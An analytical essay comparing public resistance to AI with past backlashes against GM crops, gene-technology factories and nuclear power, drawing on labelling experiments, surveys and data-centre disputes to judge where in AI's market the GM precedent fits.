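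Badges require less than certification. The organisation Not By AI offers one to creators who estimate that people made at least 90 percent of their work, and writers on the newsletter service Substack have started displaying "Made by Humans" badges, according to a column on GeekWire.

Some companies have promised not to use AI in certain ways. In 2024 the soap brand Dove pledged never to use AI to depict women in its advertising. In 2025 the American radio company iHeartMedia adopted the slogan "guaranteed human" and ruled out AI-generated presenters, but it encouraged its staff to use AI for scheduling and data analysis. British supermarkets similarly kept GM ingredients out of their own-brand food but stopped objecting to GM feed for chickens. iHeartMedia and the supermarkets gave up only the uses that their customers were likely to notice.

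Detection software could provide the outside check that these marks lack, but it would miss some AI users and falsely accuse some honest writers. In a hypothetical newsletter service, 10,000 writers display a human-made badge, and 1,000 of them use AI. If the service's detector catches 90 percent of the AI users and wrongly accuses 2 percent of the honest writers, it flags 900 AI users and 180 honest writers, so one accusation in six is false. The other 100 AI users keep their badges. The Non-GMO Project can retest a doubtful batch of corn, but a falsely accused writer has no second test to ask for.

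Wikipedia's volunteer editors went further than labeling and banned the use of AI models to write or rewrite articles. They may still use AI to translate articles from other-language editions and to tidy their own prose. Editors enforce the ban largely by reading. Since August 2025, English Wikipedia has allowed administrators to delete a page quickly if it contains clear signs of unchecked AI writing, such as references to works that do not exist or a chatbot's remark to its user. This catches careless contributors but probably misses those who check the AI's output before posting it.

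In the GeekWire column, the founder of TrueMedia.org, a group that fought political deepfakes, calls the ban "a Greenpeace moment rather than a market verdict" and argues that the most committed people made the decision. The founder predicts that the exceptions will widen and that most readers will stop caring, as most Americans did about GM corn syrup. Voluntary marks would then serve the minority who still care, as the Non-GMO Project serves wary shoppers.

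Wikipedia's editors are a small and unusual group, but so were the supermarket managers who removed GM soya in 1998 and 1999, and their decisions lasted for decades. Refusing AI is also easier for Wikipedia because its writers are unpaid, so AI would save it no wages. A commercial publisher that gave up AI would have a cost that its rivals did not. The comparison with the Non-GMO Project is weaker, because that mark depends on outside checks and not on the producer's word.

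### What a label does to people's opinion of the work

Most experiments find that people think less of the same work when they believe AI made it. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with a total of about 3,000 people. Participants rated pictures lower when the label credited AI, even when they said they could not tell the pictures from human work. Porter and Machery found the same with poems. They told some of their 696 readers that a poem was by AI, others that it was by a person, and the rest nothing. Readers who believed a machine had written the poem rated it lower, whether or not AI had written it.

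The effect can extend to things that AI did not make. Han Chen, Shuaifang Liu and their co-authors ran three experiments for the *British Food Journal* in which people saw pictures of food with or without a label identifying the image as AI-generated. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* that people who saw the label were less inclined to buy the food, thought the picture less authentic, assumed the seller had made less effort, and expected the food to taste worse. The label had a stronger negative effect when the food carried a higher price premium. Nordqvist does not give the size of these effects.

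Viewers may have been reasoning sensibly, because a restaurant that won't photograph its own dishes may also take less care with its food. If so, the label penalty is partly a judgment about the seller, and a trusted brand might avoid much of it.

AI labels do less harm to news headlines. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, but the effect was a third as large as that of labelling it false. People assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had supervised the writing. The EU exempts reviewed text, so the label will appear only where nobody took editorial responsibility, which should make it more damaging to a publisher.

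### When the label made no difference

Advertising copy is one exception. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, Zhang and Gosline (2023) showed people promotional and campaign texts written by human experts and by AI. People rated a text higher when they learned that an expert had written it, but learning that AI had written it did not lower their rating. On that evidence, a human-made mark may help the seller who uses it more than an AI label hurts a competitor.

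*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to how much opinions moved or how accurate people thought the arguments were.

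These results are hard to reconcile with those of the headline study, probably in part because the studies labeled different kinds of material. Readers can judge an argument for themselves, but they have to take a headline on trust. People also seem to value a picture or a poem partly for the effort and feeling behind it, and an AI label removes that reason for valuing it.

### Clicks and sales

All these experiments recorded ratings, intentions or opinions, as did the Harris Poll survey in *Poll finds AI labels can undercut trust in advertising* (2026). In that survey, 63 percent of consumers said they would be less likely to buy from brands that rely heavily on AI in their marketing. That figure may shrink when people make real purchases, as refusals of GM food did in the French auctions.

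The best evidence from actual sales predates ChatGPT. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot with a realistic voice. The chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient workers and four times as much as the inexperienced ones when it did not identify itself. Purchases fell by about 80 percent when it announced at the start of the call that it was a machine.

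That penalty is far larger than any that researchers have measured for GM food in shops. Customers who were told they were talking to a chatbot gave shorter replies, bought less, and considered it less knowledgeable and less sympathetic, although it followed the same script. Hostility changed their behaviour here because they could end the call without losing anything they had been looking for.

The 80 percent penalty fits best where a company uses AI in place of a person the customer expected to deal with, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI products in general. The customers had not asked for a machine to call them, whereas people who pay for a chatbot have chosen one. The penalty was also smaller when the disclosure came later in the call, and among customers with previous experience of AI, who are much more numerous now than in 2019.

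Economists used checkout records to study the effects of Vermont's GM labeling law, but nobody has yet done a similar study of AI labels. Europe's visible labels offer the first good opportunity, since researchers could compare clicks on the same company's advertisements before and after August 2026, or in Europe and elsewhere. But the comparison may miss the advertisers with the most to lose from a label, because they can photograph the real product, generate only the background, and run the advertisement without one.

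## Why resistance stopped some technologies and not others, and where AI stands

Disliking a technology has rarely been enough to stop it. Paarlberg thinks the outcome depends on when the disapproval comes, citing the three older farm technologies that survived it. Opponents can block a farm technology if they organise before most farmers have made money from it, but he thinks taking it away after that is nearly impossible.

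His oldest case is the Green Revolution. In the 1960s, breeders funded by the Rockefeller Foundation developed short-stemmed wheat and rice, which put less growth into stalks and more into grain. Yields roughly doubled where the crops had enough water and fertiliser, and India nearly doubled its wheat harvest in five years. The best-known attack on the seeds, by the Indian activist Vandana Shiva, was not published until 1991. She wrote that the seeds needed more water and chemicals, pushed farmers into debt and left harvests vulnerable by reducing diversity. Farmers kept planting them, and by 2000 modern varieties covered 71 percent of South Asia's rice land and 95 percent of its wheat land.

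Large mechanised farms and synthetic chemicals have similar histories. Strong criticism of "industrial" farming began in the 1970s, after most small American farms had merged into bigger ones and the remaining farmers were earning more. Worry about farm chemicals grew stronger after pesticide scares in the 1980s. About 40 percent of Americans now say that some or most of their food is organic, but farmers use organic methods on less than 1 percent of the country's harvested cropland, because those methods take more land and labour per bushel.

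GM crops met opposition much earlier in their history. When European fears arose in 1996, most of the world's farmers had never planted GM seed. Farmers who have never used a seed hardly notice when the government refuses to approve it, while those who have used it for ten years know what a ban would cost them and usually have a farm lobby to argue against it.

Four cases, only one of which opponents won, cannot establish a rule. Paarlberg notes that the three technologies that survived all spread before a strong environmental movement formed in the 1970s, so weak opposition may explain their survival just as well as late opposition does. He also counts anything short of wholesale rejection as a failure for opponents, though critics of farm chemicals won some large victories. In 1972, for example, the United States banned most uses of the insecticide DDT. By then, farmers had been spraying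 it for more than 25 years and had other insecticides to turn to.

Gene-edited crops are a newer test of whether early opposition is enough to stop a technology. European campaigners opposed them before farmers had planted any, and in 2018 they won the court ruling that put the crops under the GM rules. If timing alone decided the outcome, the crops should have stayed under those rules. Paarlberg expected them to be harder to block than GM crops because they contain no gene from another species, cost less to develop and leave inspectors little to detect. The EU's decision in June 2026 to loosen its rules fits that forecast better than it fits the timing argument.

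Individual products still face opposition. GMWatch's *Gene-edited banana may not be "precision bred" after all* reports that Tropic Biosciences has applied to sell a banana in England that is edited not to brown when cut, and complains that the company did not look properly for unintended changes. Unlike the first GM soybeans, this banana offers the eater a benefit, so its sales would show whether that is enough to win over consumers.

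### Soybeans, insulin and nuclear power

GM soybeans fit Paarlberg's argument well in the Americas. American farmers had planted them on more than half their soybean land by 2000, when the backlash was at its height. Brazilian farmers planted GM soybeans without official permission, and Indian farmers did the same with GM cotton. The seeds performed so well that both governments had to legalise them.

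Besides timing, soybeans had the advantage of being less noticeable to consumers, because they went into animal feed and processed food. In Europe, few farmers grew the crops that came in GM versions, so few complained when regulators blocked planting. Governments still allowed imports of GM soya in the same years, because a ban would have hurt an organised group, the numerous and influential livestock farmers who wanted cheap feed.

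In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by genetically altered bacteria. In Germany, people objected to the factories that would make it, which complicates Paarlberg's claim that Europeans took up such medicines without popular objections because patients could see the benefit. The chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin in Frankfurt, but environmental groups delayed its test plant, according to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*. In November 1989 a court ordered the company to stop building. It ruled that nobody could build or run a plant using gene technology until parliament had specifically allowed it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*.

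The authorities approved Hoechst's $66.8 million insulin plant in 1994, according to The Pharma Letter's *Hoechst Go-Ahead for Gentech Plant* (1994). Other German companies had similar trouble. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of the movement's effect on drug makers, describes the late opening of a Bayer plant meant to make a protein for people with haemophilia. In the early 1980s, German firms and researchers applied for more biotechnology patents per head than their American counterparts, but their lead faltered within a decade.

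According to Kellogg Insight's *The Fall of German Biotech*, the opponents, led by the Green Party, feared that altered bacteria would escape from laboratories and thought it wrong to manipulate living things. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site that favours the technology, says this opposition faded in the 2000s, and that the American company Eli Lilly had meanwhile started making insulin in France. Diabetics could get the drug whether or not Germany allowed the factory, so the benefit to patients protected the medicine without protecting its production in Germany.

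Nuclear power is the clearest counterexample to the idea that early profits protect a technology from public opposition. German utilities had earned money from reactors for decades, and in 2010 nuclear plants supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity. That autumn the government extended the reactors' lives. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed that decision, closed eight reactors within months and set a timetable for closing the rest. The last three shut in April 2023.

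The accident alone does not explain this, because France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept them after the same accident. Germans had protested against reactors since the 1970s, and a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had legislated a phase-out in 2002. Germany had few utilities, their customers got the same electricity from any source, and coal, gas, wind and imports could fill the gap. Millions of Asian rice farmers with no comparable alternative seed were in a much stronger position to keep their technology than a handful of power companies.

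Timing matters mainly because it determines how many people would lose something if the technology were stopped. Even an old, profitable technology can be vulnerable if it has few owners, other technologies can replace it, and a single government can shut it down.

### What the GM case has led people to expect of AI

Two universities told a House of Lords committee that AI could face a backlash like the one against GM food. Imperial College London warned that weak regulation could bring one if serious accidents happened or AI got out of control, and scientists at University College London feared one if several uses of AI turned out badly. The *Guardian* reported this evidence on 1 November 2017 in an article by Ian Sample headlined "Artificial intelligence risks GM-style public backlash, experts warn". Low (2017) reproduced text from it in *Is Artificial Intelligence Facing a Genetically-Modified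 Foods Type Backlash?*, and Hobson reprinted it in *Stop the Robots*.

The physicist Jim Al-Khalili, incoming president of the British Science Association, repeated the comparison in September 2018. He wanted greater transparency, according to City A.M.'s *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a 'backlash'*. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) brought the comparison to an American business audience.

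These warnings were right that a backlash would come, but probably wrong that accidents and lax rules would cause it. European opposition to GM food grew even though no one was proven to have been injured by eating it and the region had required official approval for GM crops since 1990. Paarlberg thinks the EU's first labels, which officials hoped would calm people, made them suspect a danger. American concern about AI jumped after the release of a chatbot that worked better than most people had expected. *Exploring the Precautionary Principle in AI Development*, which treats nuclear power and GM crops as precedents, also recommends openness and a strong safety culture. Both are sensible for their own sake, but the GM case is weak evidence that they would prevent a backlash.

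The AI Pulse essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* describes a technology that could be either GMOs or AI. In its description, a long-awaited invention reaches the market after years of American public funding and private investment. Most scientists and policy elites consider its products safe, but some commentators warn of worldwide catastrophe, and science fiction has long portrayed it as a villain.

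That description now fits AI badly in one respect, because Monsanto's executives said their seeds were safe, whereas some of the most alarming statements about AI come from the people selling it. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and that Microsoft's AI chief expected it to automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. In the magazine's view, such statements feed the backlash and may also help justify AI companies' valuations. It cites an NBC News poll in which 26 percent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively.

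*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further and argues that fear serves the companies, because it distracts people from present harms and makes AI seem like a single, powerful thing on which only its makers are experts. That may explain some of the statements, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that fear has hurt the companies more than it has helped them. An AI executive quoted by Willison (2026) denies that warnings are the main cause of the backlash and blames a decades-old distrust of companies and governments. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, thinks the warnings confirm people's existing suspicion that AI will concentrate wealth at the top.

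### Protesters, trust and the prospect of indifference

Groups such as PauseAI, which want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI models, have reason to study how European campaigners against genetically modified crops won. They were few, but they defeated large companies in about three years. The mad cow scandal and the EU's voting rules helped them, and so did Green parties, which joined the French government in 1997 and the German one in 1998.

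In 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) credits the letter with starting a global debate, but the companies kept training. Many people were worried about AI at the time, but almost no politicians supported a pause. The campaigners now have many allies in office against data centres, but far fewer on AI itself. No event since ChatGPT's release has shifted American opinion as a whole the way the scandals of 1996 shifted European opinion.

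In a 2026 column for The Manila Times, Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, argues that public acceptance of a technology depends largely on trust in institutions. Most people cannot judge a vaccine trial or a language model, she writes, so they judge whoever develops and regulates it. The share of Americans who call vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024, although little new scientific evidence explained the drop. People view AI more favorably in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden, where at least half the population trusts the government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent in the United States. She concludes that technology companies harm themselves when they weaken regulators.

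Other research supports this. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) concludes that policies will probably fail if they assume people oppose a technology because they don't understand its benefits, a belief known as the "deficit model". FoodBev Media's *Consumers open to food biotechnology, but trust remains key, study finds* reports a similar result for new foods.

Woods's own GM figures, however, show that distrust can grow without stopping the use of a technology. She notes that the share of Americans who thought GM food safe fell from 37 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2020. Farmers planted GM seed on about 90 percent of the country's soybean and corn land throughout that period. The fall may be smaller than it looks, because the later survey let people answer that they did not know enough to say. Trust probably explains much of how people feel about AI, but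 it explains less of what they do, since Americans have little trust in their government or in AI companies and about half of them use chatbots.

Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia.org, draws the opposite lesson from the GM case. In a GeekWire column, he expects readers to stop minding AI text as they stopped minding corn syrup. Besides the voluntary marks for people who still care, he relies on two similarities. Readers often can't tell AI prose from human prose, just as nobody can taste whether syrup came from GM corn. AI text also costs almost nothing to produce, so publishers who refuse it will be at a disadvantage.

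His figures are weaker than his reasoning. He cites European surveys from 2005 and 2019 that asked different questions, and the spread of GM soybeans in the United States, which reflects the choices of farmers rather than consumers. Companies mostly gave up on GM versions of foods that people could recognise. AI-generated text in a product listing is comparable to corn syrup, while an AI-generated novel or portrait is more like a fresh tomato, which people choose for its own qualities.

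*Dream machine* (2026), which looks at creative work, supports Etzioni. It argues that most of the vocal opposition to AI comes from artists, writers and heavy internet users, while a silent majority adopts it. It cites a 2024 YouGov poll across 17 markets in which nearly a third of consumers felt more positive about generative AI than a year earlier and 22 percent felt more negative. The report may well be right that opponents are outnumbered, but a small minority can succeed if it can pressure the right companies. European supermarkets removed GM soya although few of their customers had ever campaigned against it.

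The blog *Artificial Debates* predicts that anger over AI will grow because politicians will organise it. Its author thinks that "ban it" is an easier message to sell than careful regulation, that many voters are already angry enough to follow it, and that nobody has made a positive public case for AI. He cites a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 85 percent wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. He also points out that the United States banned alcohol for 13 years even though many people liked it.

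Prohibition also shows the limits of such a ban. Americans kept drinking, smugglers supplied them, and the country repealed it in 1933. So far American voters have mostly elected milder politicians than he predicts. His forecast would look stronger if a recession or a wave of layoffs gave one party a reason to campaign against AI itself.

### GM crops and AI, factor by factor

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons. It concluded that a historical analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly, because it can supply concepts, show past mistakes to avoid and make radical proposals thinkable. Hatz does not claim that an analogy can predict an outcome. The GM analogy is likewise most useful as a list of factors that affected one outcome and that anyone can check in another case.

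**Benefit visible to the user.** Shoppers saw no benefit from the first GM foods. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax form benefits within seconds, which makes rejection less likely. But the burdens of AI often fall on other people. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reports a projection that household electricity rates in Virginia, the centre of the American data-centre boom, will rise by up to 25 percent by 2030. Households that never use AI would pay the higher rates too. Similarly, European shoppers bore what they saw as the risk of GM soya while American farmers saved money. Rejection becomes more likely when the people who bear the burdens are not the ones who benefit.

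**Timing.** If Paarlberg is right, opponents of chatbots came too late, because hundreds of millions of people had adopted them before any campaign had much support. Even so, Baumann and colleagues found that Swiss acceptance of AI fell in the same period. Data centres are different because each new one needs its own decision. People in a town where one is proposed have gained nothing from it yet, even if they already use data centres elsewhere, so opponents are not too late at each new site.

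Rejecting a technology is easier when there is a cheap substitute. A British supermarket could replace GM soya with non-GM beans from Brazil at little cost. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up substantial value because of harm that would fall on others, and the supermarkets' decision hardly qualifies, because they gave up so little. The nearest substitute for one company's AI is usually another company's. Doing without AI means paying a person or spending more time, and for routine office work the extra expense or time is large. This makes rejection of AI less likely, except where customers prefer human work and will pay for it.

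**Who can refuse for others.** A few supermarket chains could keep GM food from shoppers by refusing to stock it. Nobody has similar control over chatbots, which people can open in a browser. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, could remove AI apps, but both sell AI themselves. Schools, publishers and employers can refuse AI within their own organisations, and councils can refuse data centres. Some customers have protected themselves against such refusals. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes a government contract that bars its suppliers from halting service because of a boycott. This factor therefore makes a GM-style rejection less likely for most AI software, but much more likely for data centres. In October 2024, one town's board of aldermen effectively ended a project by removing data centres from the permitted uses of land.

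People's refusal of a technology rarely lasts when nobody can check whether it has been used. Buyers could enforce their refusal of GM grain with a laboratory test, but no equally reliable test exists for AI text. Paarlberg expects some gene-edited crops to be planted secretly because they are also hard to detect, and AI text has already spread that way. People resent discovering what a seller hid from them, and one exposed company may do its whole industry some harm. On balance, though, the lack of a reliable test points towards quiet adoption of AI.

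**State rivalry.** Governments competed over GM crops too, but mostly for trade. In *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute* (2001), Vogel and Cadot saw the dispute as one over market access, in which American and Swiss companies had a head start. Europe could refuse to grow the crops without losing much power, and it kept buying them. According to *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), by ITIF, an American think tank that favours the technology, the industry moved most of its assets to the Americas, and Europe became the largest importer of GM commodities until China overtook it.

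The United States and China treat AI as a matter of military supremacy. Testbiotech (2026), a German group critical of genetic engineering, fears that their rivalry will lead governments to accept risks in both AI and biotechnology that they would otherwise refuse. The rivalry makes a national ban much less likely for AI than it was for GM crops, but it has had little effect on county planning boards.

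**Investors' exposure.** Monsanto could drop its potato and rely on soybeans. AI companies have less room to retreat, because investors have valued them on growth that has yet to happen. Woods notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending more cash than they took in, and that they needed more users, business customers and permits to justify valuations then close to $1 trillion. A backlash that only slows growth could therefore do them great harm. According to Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI*, local opposition blocked or delayed 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. This exposure also gives the industry a reason to fight the backlash, and the same article reports that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections. This is the one factor on which AI looks more vulnerable than GM crops did, although it affects the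 companies' valuations more than the use of their products.

### Where in AI's market the precedent fits

People judged the uses of genetic engineering in medicine, food and factories separately, and there is no reason to expect them to judge all uses of AI alike. Even the AI industry now separates such uses when it compares AI with other technologies. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* covers the governance of genome editing in both medicine and agriculture.

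| Part of the market | Who gains most | Who can refuse for others | Closest GM case | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | AI companies, and users elsewhere | Councils, states, local voters | Hoechst's insulin factory | Close |
| Creative work | Whoever commissions the work | Publishers, broadcasters, editors | Potatoes for french fries | Close for work sold under an artist's name |
| Consumer gadgets | The maker, and some buyers | Makers and retailers | Labelled tomato paste | Partial |
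| Business software | The firm that buys it | The firm's managers, regulators | Soya for oil and feed | Poor |
| Chatbots people choose | The user | Schools and employers, in part | Insulin as a medicine | Poor |

Creative work and business software differ mainly in how much a company saves by using AI. In a hypothetical example, a publisher expects to sell 5,000 copies of a novel and earn $4 on each, or $20,000. An illustrator charges $1,500 for the cover and an AI image costs $10. Using AI would save $1,490, about 7 percent of the expected earnings, so the publisher should hire the illustrator if it thinks an AI cover will put off more than 7 percent of buyers.

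An insurer might have 500,000 customers who each bring in $40 a year, or $20 million in all. Its staff answer two million enquiries a year at $5 each, and AI could answer them for 50 cents each, saving $9 million. The insurer would have to lose 45 percent of its customers to cancel out that saving. Even if its customers dislike AI more than the publisher's readers do, the insurer will probably still use it.

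Publishers, like the restaurant chains that refused GM potatoes, would save little by using the technology and could lose a lot in a scandal. Experiments with labelled pictures and poems suggest that readers also care who wrote a novel. The comparison is weaker for stock photographs, product descriptions and advertising backgrounds, which nobody buys because of who made them. It also depends on a few large buyers continuing to refuse. Authors can bypass publishers by publishing online, but potato growers could not get their crop into McDonald's restaurants without the company's agreement.

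Gadgets are a case in between. In a 2024 study by Cicek and co-workers at Washington State University, listed on the website of the marketing firm Dejan, more than 1,000 American adults saw product descriptions with and without the word "AI". People were less inclined to buy in every product category when the word appeared, apparently because they felt less trust. The study measured intentions, not purchases, and experience with GM food suggests that the effect in shops would be smaller. European law made food makers label GM food, but nothing obliges the maker of a washing machine to call its software AI, so if the effect is real, companies may stop using the word long before they stop using the technology.

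The GM precedent fits business software worst. The firm that pays for the software also gets the benefit, as farmers did with GM soybeans, and its customers rarely see the software. They do notice when a machine replaces a person they expected to speak to, so voice calls and chat windows are more exposed to backlash than accounting or programming. Objections are more likely to come from employees, who had no counterpart in the fight over GM food because European shoppers didn't fear losing their jobs to it. That fear could make resistance at work stronger than the GM case suggests, though workers who refuse a tool risk more than shoppers who avoid a product.

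Chatbots resemble genetically engineered insulin in that the people who want them benefit directly and don't much mind how they work. AI companies are less secure than this comparison suggests, because diabetics needed insulin to live, while most people could give up chatbots with some annoyance. The number of people who would be annoyed is what protects chatbots from a backlash.

Data centres are the part of AI that best fits the pattern of earlier resistance, and Hoechst's insulin factory is a closer precedent for them than any crop. Explaining AI better would not remove neighbours' objections to noise, bills and water use. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* lists noise among the objections to wind turbines, which are neither secret nor futuristic. The court that stopped Hoechst in 1989 ruled in effect that building must wait for rules, and most American moratoria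 now impose the same condition. Germany's parliament passed a gene technology law in 1990, and Hoechst got its permit in 1994. In the meantime, patients used insulin made elsewhere.

Hoechst needed only one plant, though, and a few factories could supply insulin to a continent. AI companies want hundreds of sites at once, and demand for computing grows with every new use. Towns that refuse a data centre now can count on others to host it, as Germany could count on France for insulin. If enough towns refuse at once, AI will become scarcer or more expensive for everyone, including daily users who voted against the data centres.
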